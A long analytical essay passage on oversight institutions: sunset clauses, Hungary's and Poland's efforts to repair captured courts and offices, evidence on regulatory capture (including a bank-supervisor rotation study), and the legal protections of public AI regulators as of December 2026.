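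Gersen still favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks. Legislators know least just after a shock, when the public is also most frightened, and an expiry date lets them act at once and correct themselves later. But he also warns that companies that expect a law to lapse will put off costly changes, so the law looks ineffective when its renewal comes up. A regulator with a three-year mandate may fail only because the industry waited for the mandate to expire.

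His evidence on renewals is anecdotal, as he acknowledges, and little has replaced it. In 2018 the legal scholar Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov published a multi-method study of temporary laws and still found little research on how legislatures use them in practice, according to the abstract reproduced by Election Law Blog. For decades, people had recommended sunset clauses as a way to experiment with laws without checking whether legislatures used them that way.

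Supporters of a new oversight body may accept an expiry date to win votes. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel examined bills in the 110th Congress (2007–2008) and found that those with sunset provisions were more likely to pass. But sponsors choose which bills get an expiry date, so the effect of the clause itself is hard to isolate.

*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) avoids this problem with an experiment, in which 1,639 American adults were randomly assigned to read one of 18 versions of a bill. The bills concerned drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. The versions leaned liberal, conservative or neither way, and had no expiry date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation.

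Expiry dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to back conservative bills, but did not make conservatives more willing to back liberal ones. The survey took place in autumn 2019, under a Republican president, and only about 90 people read each version, so the asymmetry may not recur. Members of Congress, who routinely trade votes, may also behave differently from survey respondents. Even so, the result is a reason to check that a sunset clause would win votes before giving up a regulator's permanence to get them.

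The boldest claims for sunset laws concern economic growth. *An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) uses about sixty years of data to compare US states before and after they adopted sunset laws with states that had not yet adopted them. It estimates that the laws raised GDP per person by $14,000, or 59.8 percent. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute gives 27 percent within ten years, with gains tapering off after about five years. It also reports that the effect is meaningfully smaller when the comparison leaves out badly matched states, and that some groups of adopters show losses.

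These figures are too large to be the effect of reviewing state agencies. A gain of 27 percent in ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is more than the roughly 2 percent at which American income per person normally grows. The states that adopted sunset laws probably differed from the rest in other ways that affected growth, such as oil or migration to the South.

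The same study also compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that had previously followed a similar path. By this method, only Tennessee shows a robust gain, about $3,000 per person. Since 1991, its administrative rules have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. The institute employs Quandt and campaigns for such laws, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the Tennessee result wrong, though a gain in only one state is weak evidence.

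Growth and the number of rules don't measure whether oversight works. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all fifty states, found that sunset provisions were the most effective way to reduce the amount of regulation. But a state could get the same reduction by clearing out obsolete rules or by losing useful ones.

### Real review and routine renewal

An expiry date restrains a power only if renewal takes some effort. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have since extended it more than forty times. Congress can end an emergency by law, but the president can veto that law, as Donald Trump did in 2019. A sunset clause therefore does little unless someone other than the holder of the power decides whether to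 renew it.

That person also needs evidence. A law can require an evaluation some months before the deadline by someone who neither holds the power nor wants it abolished. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes giving this task to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies. They would check whether major regulations had the predicted costs and benefits, starting with a pilot study. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, so the evaluators need protection too.

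Holding a separate vote on renewal also matters. If Congress puts Section 702 into the defence bill, a member who objects to warrantless searches can vote against it only by also voting against soldiers' pay. Limits on extensions serve a similar purpose, because a legislature that can always add three months can keep postponing the decision. The Archbridge Institute likewise recommends affirmative votes, no automatic extensions and significant procedural hurdles to renewal.

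That advice is good for surveillance powers but bad for an election commission. Each of these features makes a lapse more likely, and the people under investigation want a lapse. An oversight body is safer if its renewal is part of a must-pass bill, and if it keeps working during a deadlock, as collection under Section 702 has done since June. Congress also gets round its own deadlines by still funding programmes whose authorisation has expired, and it spent about half a trillion dollars on them in 2024. Critics call this sloppy, but it has kept open many agencies that a stricter rule would have closed.

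A sunset law can require periodic review of an oversight body without setting an expiry date for it. The Texas Ethics Commission enforces the state's rules on campaign money and lobbying, so legislators are among the people it oversees. Texas law puts the commission through the same sunset review as other agencies, including a staff study and public hearings, but exempts it from the rule that abolishes an agency unless the legislature renews it.

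## Repairing a protected body after it has been captured

A review can show that an oversight body is captured, but it doesn't replace the members. Their protection from dismissal leaves a new government with a dilemma:

1. The members hold office under valid law, and their terms have years to run.
2. A special law that removes them breaks the protection of tenure.
3. If the members stay, the body stays captured.
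4. The government must therefore either break a rule that oversight depends on or accept a body that does not oversee.

Poland has faced this dilemma since its government changed in 2023, and Hungary since April 2026.

### Which premise to reject

The first premise fails if the appointment was unlawful. In 2024 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, took the view that someone whose appointment was unconstitutional cannot claim constitutional protection, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026). This reasoning applies to the Polish constitutional judges who took seats parliament had already validly filled. It helps less in Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had enough votes to change the selection rules and then make appointments that complied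 with them.

The Helsinki Committee, a human rights group in Budapest, therefore disputes the second premise. It argues that tenure is a means of preserving the rule of law and can give way when the two conflict. It would still require any removal to have clear public reasons, follow broad consultation, avoid disproportionate harm and leave the choice of successors to an independent procedure. Those conditions matter because any new government can accuse its predecessor of capturing the courts. Orbán himself called his 2010 victory a revolution at the voting booths and took it as a mandate to rebuild the state.

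Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton professor who has studied Hungary for decades, admits that removing officials may break national law. But she argues in an interview, Gultasli's *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, that European treaties also bind Hungary, so a government that breaks a national rule to meet European standards is resolving a conflict between two laws. European law also protects tenure, however. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Hungary for ending the term of its Supreme Court president, András Baka, after he criticised the government. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for dismissing its data protection commissioner early. Fidesz had ended both terms with one-off constitutional provisions, and its successors later used the same technique.

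Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) argues that the choice is less stark because Hungary's constitution already had a procedure for impeaching a president. The Helsinki Committee replies that the Constitutional Court would have decided the case with no deadline, and that Fidesz had shaped that court.

Officials who face removal usually reject the third premise. A Fidesz majority elected Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, in 2024. He told the Venice Commission that he was a neutral head of state and that the new government feared his vetoes.

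### How Fidesz's protections gave way

Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to write a new constitution, which took effect in 2012. Parliament amended it fifteen times in fifteen years. The constitution reserved 38 areas for cardinal laws, which need two thirds of the votes. Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Repair!* (2026), by the Hungarian lawyer Pál Sonnevend, notes that the official list of such laws runs to 69 pages. Some of them entrenched ordinary policy, such as social welfare.

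The party also filled offices whose terms would outlast an election defeat. The chief prosecutor had a nine-year term and constitutional judges had twelve-year terms. By 2026, 11 of the Constitutional Court's 15 judges had taken office without the opposition's consent, and only five of the 15 terms were due to end within four years.

One protection, the Fiscal Council's veto over Hungary's budget, could have brought down a government. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, explains that parliament could not pass a budget without the three-member council's consent, and that the president could dissolve parliament if it had no budget by 31 March. Orbán's government had appointed all three members, for terms ending in 2029, 2031 and 2034. Two of them could have blocked the budget, which would have let a president friendly to Orbán call a new election.

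On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats with about 54 percent of the vote. A two-thirds majority requires 133 seats, so with nine fewer, Tisza could not lawfully have removed any of these obstacles alone. With 141, it could rewrite the cardinal laws and the terms of office together. The long terms, like the cardinal laws, protected officeholders only until another party won two thirds of the seats.

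Fidesz had also given up a protection that might have helped it when a 2013 amendment barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. In June 2026, Sulyok instead asked the court for an abstract ruling on whether an amendment could end an official's term early. Seven of the 15 judges then withdrew, citing conflicts of interest, and the court dropped the case because it needs ten judges to decide, as Daily News Hungary reported.

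### The 17th amendment

The government published its draft on 22 June and allowed five days for comments. Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session. Its main provisions were these:

- The president's term ended the day after the amendment took effect. His successor serves until a new constitution comes into force, for five years at most.
- Parliament can in future remove a president who refuses to sign a constitutional amendment (New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026)).
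- Constitutional judges must retire at 70, including those already in office.
- Anyone who has sat in parliament for 12 years may not stand again.

The amendment also cut the number of areas that need cardinal laws. It let constitutional judges elect their own president again and restored their power to review tax and budget laws. The bill sent to parliament abolished the Fiscal Council's veto as well, according to IntelliNews' *Hungarian government's planned constitutional change paves way to remove president* (2026).

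Sulyok still had to sign the amendment that ended his own term, and Tisza threatened to impeach him if he refused. He signed on 18 July, more than two years before his term was due to end. Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026) reports his complaint that the presidency had become subservient to the executive and no longer served as a check. The complaint has merit as applied to the removal procedure, which will outlast the dispute over him and leaves later presidents unable to delay an amendment. But his own record weakens his defence of the office, because in 2025 he signed, without comment, an amendment that let a minister suspend the citizenship of dual nationals.

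At the Constitutional Court, four judges lost their seats on 1 September. One was the court's president, Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz whose term ran until 2037. As chief prosecutor he had never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle. The age limit was not new. It had applied until 2013, when Fidesz lifted it, according to Human Rights Watch, so that five judges it preferred could stay. Hungarian lawyers had discussed two more thorough ways to repair the court:

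| Rule | Judges who leave | Judges who stay | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retirement at 70 (adopted) | 4 | 11, of whom Fidesz chose 7 alone | Age has nothing to do with how a judge was chosen |
| End the term of every judge elected without the opposition | 11 | 4 | Too few to decide cases until parliament fills the seats |
| A new court of 11 judges, elected with opposition support | All 15, after a transition | None | Fidesz could block the elections |

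Sonnevend preferred the age limit for a quick repair because replacing four of the 15 judges cannot look like a takeover. That is true of the first step, but five judges' terms end within four years. If none of those five is among the four replaced, Tisza could choose a majority of the court, nine of 15, by 2030.

The government was more cautious with the heads of the ordinary courts. It left judges to start any recall, and parliament would then probably act only if two thirds of the judges voting agreed. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026) calls this highly dysfunctional. If 60 percent of judges voted against the president of the supreme court, he would stay in office with most of his colleagues openly opposed to him. The Helsinki Committee, where all three work, adds that judges who sign a failed petition can expect retaliation.

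### Poland without the votes

Poland's new government took office in December 2023 with a majority too small to amend the constitution or reach the three fifths needed to override a presidential veto. Andrzej Duda, an ally of the defeated Law and Justice party, was president until August 2025, when the party's candidate, Karol Nawrocki, succeeded him.

Poland also had far more disputed judges than Hungary. Law and Justice had let politicians choose most of the council that nominates judges. By Scheppele's count, some 3,500 judges got their posts in those years, and no country has enough spare judges to replace that many at once.

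The first justice minister, Adam Bodnar, proposed sorting these judges into three groups. Those who had come up through the normal training would stay, those whom the council had promoted would return to their old posts, and outsiders brought in at the top would leave. In October 2024 the Venice Commission objected that automatic demotion amounts to removing a judge, according to Brussels Signal's *Council of Europe commission report is a punch on the nose* (2024). Scheppele thinks the commission was blindly formal, since it had told the previous government not to pass the laws it was now protecting.

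A later bill would send about 1,200 judges back to their former posts and make them compete again for the posts they hold now. The Venice Commission was friendlier to this bill, backing its aims in a March 2026 opinion and calling the scale of the irregularities "unprecedented". But it wanted most of the judges to stay in place until the new competitions finish, and it wanted courts to review the results (Polskie Radio's *Venice Commission formally adopts opinion on Poland's 'neo-judge' legislation* (2026)). This approach would be slower than dismissal, but it would give each judge a hearing and keep the courts open.

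Even a well-designed bill needs the signature of President Nawrocki, who has proposed his own judiciary bill. The speaker of the lower house said in February that his lawyers thought this bill violated judicial independence, and that he would send it to the Venice Commission too (Polskie Radio's *Polish parliament to seek Venice Commission review of president's judiciary bill* (2026)). In July 2026, Scheppele credited the coalition with only modest gains after almost three years. The next parliamentary election is due in 2027.

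The government has refused to publish the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings, which keeps them from taking effect. Scheppele concedes that this is neither elegant nor legal. It may also be the most dangerous precedent in either country, because it needs no vote, has no end date, and could be used by any later government against a court that has not been captured.

Poland has a stronger legal case for repair than Hungary, because some of its appointments broke the law from the start and the European Court of Human Rights has told it to fix the system. Hungary's appointments mostly followed the rules, but its government has enough votes in parliament to make repairs. So far, how much each country has repaired has depended on whether its government had enough votes.

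### Repair or takeover?

Wojciech Sadurski, a Polish-born constitutional scholar, is wary of the mandate Tisza claims. In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, Sadurski (2026) points out that Fidesz also won 54 percent of the vote in 2022 and got 68 percent of the seats, compared with Tisza's 70 percent. He writes that Magyar has chosen to fight fire with fire, and leaves open whether this bodes well for democracy. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers the dismissals of Sulyok and Polt dangerous but necessary.

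Scheppele is more hopeful because several of the changes limit Magyar. An earlier amendment limits prime ministers to eight years in total, which bars Orbán but will also bar Magyar. Fewer cardinal laws and shorter terms will make it easier for the next government to undo what this one does, whereas Orbán had made it harder for his successors. But she would have started with the Constitutional Court instead of the president, and she worries that the draft for a new office to recover stolen state assets did not provide for judicial review.

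Fidesz gave the Venice Commission its own objections on 29 October. According to Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026), the party said the amendment cut short the terms of the president and five constitutional judges (the Helsinki Committee counts four), barred experienced politicians from parliament, and gave the asset office wide powers with few legal remedies against them.

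These objections need an answer, even though their source is hypocritical. Eörsi (2026), in *Sulyok a Velencei Bizottságnál is rossz helyen keresi vélt igazát*, notes that Fidesz ignored the Venice Commission's opinions when it was in power, but people who want the repair to succeed share two of the objections. Scheppele has the same worry about the asset office, and the Helsinki Committee opposed the 12-year limit because it affects the opposition first. Gergely Gulyás, Fidesz's former parliamentary leader, cannot stand at the next election, while a Tisza member who entered parliament in 2026 can sit until 2038. Nobody has explained how this limit helps to restore a captured body.

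Scheppele cites research on democracies that recovered from authoritarian rule in the last thirty years, which found that 90 percent of them declined again within five years. She takes this as a reason to remove the old appointees quickly. The figure does show that winning one election is not enough, but it doesn't compare governments that removed their predecessors' appointees with governments that waited, so it can't show that overriding tenure protections makes another decline less likely. A new government that takes over the courts could also cause the next decline.

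### What a lawful repair would need

General rules are safer than personal ones because they also bind the people who write them. The clause removing President Sulyok was plainly personal. In Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), the lawyer Nóra Chronowski says it arguably wasn't, since he could stand again and the government was open about its target. But openness doesn't make a rule general. Her better argument is that the case was exceptional. If so, the government should have written down what he did wrong. Its official explanation contained little beyond a mandate from the voters and a loss of public trust, wording that the next two-thirds majority could copy against an honest president.

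A rule can also be general in form but chosen to target particular people. The useful test is whether it selects people by the defect that justifies the repair. The Helsinki Committee's proposal for the Constitutional Court passes because it covers every judge elected without the opposition and lets them be candidates again. Poland's bill also passes because it covers appointments through the politicised council. Hungary's age limit passes only in part. It undoes a change that Fidesz made for its own judges, but it leaves seven of Fidesz's nominees in place because they are younger than the limit.

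Outside review is most useful before a removal takes effect. Sulyok wrote to the Venice Commission on 29 May, and a delegation visited Budapest on 2 July. Magyar said afterwards that it had voiced no criticism (Telex's *Venice Commission delegation voiced no criticism of constitutional amendment to remove President* (2026)). The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission President concludes visit to Hungary* describes talks about working methods and the timing of the amendment, which do not amount to an endorsement. Parliament voted eleven days after the visit. The commission postponed the case until October, and the government then added questions about the planned new constitution. Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, reports that the commission is expected to adopt its opinion on 11 or 12 December, almost five months after Sulyok left.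 The opinion can still influence the new constitution, but it is unlikely to lead to his reinstatement.

Agreement beyond the governing party is the hardest condition to meet, because the main opposition party is the one that captured the body. If Fidesz had a veto over removals, it could block all of them. It would be better to let the new majority end members' terms under a general rule but require votes from outside the majority to choose their successors, with a fallback if the opposition stalls. German states have begun to write such fallbacks for their own constitutional courts. Hungary took a step in this direction for its supreme court, whose president must now come from a list of up to three candidates chosen by judges. It adopted no comparable rule for the Constitutional Court, so Tisza can fill the vacant seats alone.

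Exceptional powers should also expire. The preamble describes the amendment as a bridge to a new constitution, and the new president's term is limited to five years. But the interim rules have no fixed end date, and the majority that benefits from them decides when they end. As Fazekas and her colleagues point out, the dismissals can't expire, so this part of the package needed better reasons and more time than the rest.

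Hungary's electoral system underlies all of this. It gives the winning party extra seats through a rule called winner compensation, and Sonnevend calculates that without it Fidesz would not have reached two thirds of the seats in 2014, 2018 or 2022. Parliament could abolish the rule by statute, which would protect the repaired court more than any clause about judges would, and would make it harder for Tisza to win another two-thirds majority.

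## Why protection from politicians does not protect against industry

The captured bodies in Hungary and Poland served politicians. Regulators can also come to serve the companies they regulate, and fixed terms and for-cause protection do little to prevent this. Those rules stop a government from dismissing officials, but companies never had that power and influence regulators in other ways.

### How companies influence officials they cannot dismiss

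Companies usually have more at stake in a rule than any of their customers do. Suppose a rule adds $5 a year to the bills of 20 million customers, and five companies share the $100 million equally. Each company gains $20 million a year, enough to pay for lobbyists and lawyers, while hardly any customer will give up an afternoon to save $5. Even an official with a guaranteed 14-year term will still hear from the companies every week and almost never from customers. In 1971 the economist George Stigler built a theory on this imbalance, arguing that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves them. His examples were occupational licences and limits on truck weights that helped the railways.

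Regulators also depend on companies for information, since a bank knows its own loans better than any examiner. Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, points out that an agency acting in good faith can still help an industry if it lacks the means to question what companies tell it. Too much information can have the same effect. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has described how companies overwhelm agencies with technical submissions that the agencies are legally required to consider.

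The hope of a future job in the industry can make an official lenient without any bribe or promise. A fixed term may make this worse, because an official who cannot be reappointed has no reason to please the government but knows exactly when he will need another employer.

Officials may also come to see the world as the industry does. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls this cultural capture and gives three reasons: people more readily adopt the views of those they see as part of their own group, those with higher status, and those they know socially. In experiments, people treat members of their own group better even when the groups are arbitrary. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the company's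 existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Evaluators who work inside AI companies face the same risk.

Kwak's theory is plausible but hard to test. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes.

Finally, companies can influence a regulator's budget, first by persuading legislators to cut it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had nearly 1,000 staff in 1980 and about 400 in 2007, although the law protected its commissioners from dismissal throughout. Companies may also pay the regulator directly. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress later abolished, was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and lenders could change supervisors by changing their type of charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to it in 2007 while its previous supervisors were becoming stricter.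 Kwak considers the office perhaps the worst offender among the federal bank regulators. It let one struggling bank backdate new capital to look healthier.

### What counts as proof

People often call an agency captured because an industry likes its decisions. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider that far too loose. By their definition, capture means that regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore:

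1. say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can challenge;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
3. show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to cause a good part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss mainly criticize Stigler, who wanted to infer the purpose of a law from its effects. Almost every rule benefits somebody, so his method nearly always identifies a beneficiary who can be accused of having bought the rule. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the American market, may be the best-documented case of capture in the United States, but they find the proof of industry's part incomplete even there.

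Carpenter and Moss also object to treating capture as all or nothing. They call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Stigler's followers tended to recommend deregulation as the cure, but an industry may want deregulation. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when companies get rules weakened or left unenforced against the public interest.

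Bagley shows how hard it can be to tell whether industry influence is behind an agency's poor reputation. The American pipeline safety agency had such a reputation in 2010, after accidents had killed 60 people in five years. Industry influence could explain this, but so could weak legal powers, a small budget, incompetent staff or lax state agencies. It was also possible that preventing every explosion would cost too much.

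Requiring proof of intent makes sense before abolishing an agency or accusing its officials, but it is less useful when designing one. A designer needs to know what makes officials lenient, whether or not anyone intended it. An official who trusts bankers because they resemble him may favour them for years without any bank having planned it, and the public loses just as much as if one had.

### Banks that alternate between supervisors

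One of the best studies of lenient regulators is *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), which compares federal and state supervisors of American banks. Comparing them is normally difficult because banks choose between a state and a national charter, and weak banks may pick the supervisor they expect to be more lenient. A difference in ratings could then reflect differences between the banks rather than between the supervisors.

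A 1994 law intended to cut red tape removed this problem for many state-chartered banks. Federal and state supervisors began to take turns examining them, usually every 12 or 18 months. The calendar decided whose turn it was, whatever the bank's condition, so the same bank met both supervisors under the same rules. In simplified form, Agarwal and colleagues estimate

rating = β × (federal supervisor) + bank effect + quarter effect + error.

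The bank effect removes lasting differences between banks, and the quarter effect removes changes that hit all banks at once. β then measures the average difference the supervisor makes. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5, and only banks with a 1 or 2 took part in the rotation. The data cover 1996 to 2010.

Federal supervisors were tougher on all six parts of the rating. The gap was largest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion. Overall, a switch from a state to a federal supervisor worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's ratings over time. State supervisors also reversed some of the downgrades:

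| Federal partner in the rotation | Downgrades by federal supervisor | Downgrades by state | Upgrades by federal supervisor | Upgrades by state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Reserve | 73% | 27% | 35% | 65% |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | 60% | 40% | 46% | 54% |
| Both together | 62% | 38% | 45% | 55% |

Under federal supervision, banks held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before federal examiners were due, which probably made the gap in ratings look smaller than it was.

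Leniency seems to have done harm. States with softer supervisors had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of their bailout money by September 2012. Banks were also more likely to get into serious trouble later if their past federal ratings had been unusually harsh compared with their state ratings. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap was associated with a 40 percent higher risk. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the evidence is not clearly causal, because which states had lenient supervisors was not determined by a preset schedule.

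The data don't support the usual suspicion that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. Examiners in lenient states were less likely to move into private finance. A state's general level of corruption did not predict leniency, but local unemployment did. When unemployment rose by one standard deviation, the gap between state and federal ratings widened by about half. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were stricter. An earlier version of the paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), suggested that capture by industry explained some of the difference between states, but the later version leaves this out.

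Budget pressure remains a possible explanation, since state supervisors were especially lenient towards large banks, which pay them higher fees. But large banks also employ more people and are harder to examine, and either could explain the same result. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, most of this leniency would not count as capture, because state officials were apparently trying to protect local jobs, though the banks benefited too.

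The study also shows a weakness in having two overseers take turns. Before the rotation, both supervisors examined a bank at the same time, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that the stricter one prevailed. Once they took turns, ratings became more lenient than at similar banks whose supervision had not changed, because rotation let a lenient supervisor undo the work of a strict one. Using the worse of a bank's last two ratings would prevent this, but a bank that had improved would wait longer for an upgrade.

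### When officials leave for industry

Other research also complicates the suspicion that officials go easy on future employers. In a 2015 study, Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. They reported that, on the whole, the prospect of a job at a private law firm made these lawyers enforce the law harder. Winning difficult cases shows prospective employers how skilled a lawyer is.

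David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that more people moved between banks and their regulators when enforcement was strict. If banks were mainly rewarding leniency, the opposite would be expected. They think banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of demanding rules. That gives officials a different bad incentive, to make the rules complicated.

In 2018 Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and also granted more to other likely employers. The extra patents seemed to be of lower quality.

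The difference may lie in what the future employer wants from the official. A law firm wants someone who can win cases, and courtroom results are public. But a patent applicant benefits directly from a generous examiner, and outsiders seldom notice one weak patent among thousands. If so, restrictions on later jobs matter most for officials who make many small, obscure decisions about particular companies.

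### Protections aimed at industry

Protection from dismissal is neither the only way to insulate an agency nor necessarily the best, according to *Insulating Agencies* (Barkow, 2010). The legal scholar Rachel Barkow argues that legislators often make agencies independent because they fear interest groups, while lawyers have concentrated on independence from the president. Gillian Metzger's review for Jotwell lists the features that Barkow thinks lawyers have neglected. They work in different ways:

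- Guaranteed funding means that companies gain less by lobbying for budget cuts.
- Requirements of expertise, and limits on moving to and from industry, affect whom an agency hires and whom its staff want to please.
- Powers to collect and publish data make it less dependent on what companies choose to reveal.
- Ties to other agencies and to the states give it allies, who may act when it does not.
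- The right to testify to Congress and to represent itself in court lets it make its case without another department's permission.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, founded in 2010, has several of these features. It gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't depend on an annual vote in Congress, and state attorneys general can enforce much of the law it administers. But guaranteed funding helps only if the agency's head asks for it. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

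Bagley's main criticism is that Barkow's list does little for an agency that is already captured. Congress could redesign the agency, but voters would hardly notice and the industry would fight back. He proposes a separate body within the executive branch to investigate and report on capture. Existing inspectors general mostly look for fraud and waste. The president could dismiss the people running the new body, just as he can dismiss inspectors general.

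*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes giving a public-interest group outside government the same information as the regulator, a seat at negotiations between regulator and company, and the same right to sue or prosecute. In workplace safety, the group might be a trade union with its own safety representatives. A company would then have to win over both the regulator and the group, because the group could object to an overly generous deal during negotiations or take the company to court itself.

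The group could be captured too, or might reject sensible compromises to please its members. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting rival groups compete for the role. This works only where such groups exist and can afford experts. Companies will also resist sharing trade secrets with an organisation that campaigns against them.

Rotating inspectors gives them less time to make friends at a company, and each new inspector may notice what the last one missed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long they stay at one site. The drawback is that each new inspector has to learn the plant.

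In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. In a field experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were far more truthful and that the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

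A duty to publish lets outsiders compare inspectors. American bank ratings are confidential, so depositors and journalists could not have discovered the gap between inspectors that Agarwal and colleagues found with Federal Reserve data. Publishing a bad rating at once might start a run on the bank, but a supervisor could publish averages for each state, or individual ratings after some years. The law can also delay public warnings. The Consumer Product Safety Commission generally has to let a manufacturer comment before it releases information that identifies the manufacturer's product.

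### Independence and expertise

All of these remedies can reduce expertise as well as industry influence, because the people who understand an industry best usually work in it, used to work in it or could easily get a job there. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* notes that financial firms know more than their regulators, who therefore need frequent contact with them, and that it is hard to judge objectively whether this contact is essential or corrupting. A long ban on later jobs in the industry removes a temptation but may put off good applicants. Refusing to hire from the industry keeps out its habits of thought, but also its knowledge.

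The bank study suggests that too little expertise is also dangerous. The stricter state agencies had more experienced and better-trained staff, and banks and other financial firms preferred to hire their examiners. Cutting off contact with industry could therefore produce examiners who are independent but easy to fool. It may be better to let people with industry experience do the inspections, and leave decisions about penalties to officials who accept a long ban on working in the industry. Those officials would still depend on the inspectors' findings, so they would need a way to check them, such as a second inspection of a random sample of companies.

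## Which devices could protect public AI regulators

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and employ most of the people who understand them, so regulators have an especially hard time finding independent experts. The public bodies that oversee these companies are also very new, and most have little legal protection against politicians or industry.

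### The bodies that exist in December 2026

The US Commerce Department set up the American body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It recently got a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress did not vote on its creation or on either name change. In June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had backed a bill to establish the center in law. But by mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

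The center's new director lost the job within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of the parent institute is now acting director. The center gets $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its test reports. Two former officials said its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could soften the center's findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring it more money. A June executive order on AI didn't mention the center and gave the job of measuring models' hacking abilities to the Treasury and two security agencies, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted. Nobody has shown that anyone planned these events together, though a deliberate attempt to weaken the center might look much the same.

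Meanwhile, President Trump asked the leading companies for a voluntary safety pact in September and announced a new White House group in October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Because the pact is voluntary, a later president could drop it without asking Congress.

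| Body | Who chooses its head | Money | Strongest power | Who could abolish it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US center (CAISI) | Commerce Department | $10 million a year | Testing models that companies agree to share | The commerce secretary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its government department | About eight times the US figure | Testing models that companies agree to share | A minister |
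| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Ordering a model off the market; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | The Commission, though its powers would survive |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | Governor; voters | State budget | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | State legislature and governor |
| New York's office in its financial regulator | The regulator's superintendent, whom the governor appoints | The regulator mostly charges the companies it supervises | Penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations | State legislature and governor |

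Britain's institute has far more money than the American center but no better legal protection. Ministers created it in 2023 without a statute. In 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and dropped bias and free speech from its remit, again without a vote in Parliament. Both bodies depend on companies for access. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements between the American center and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A company that signs one agreement can presumably decline to sign the next.

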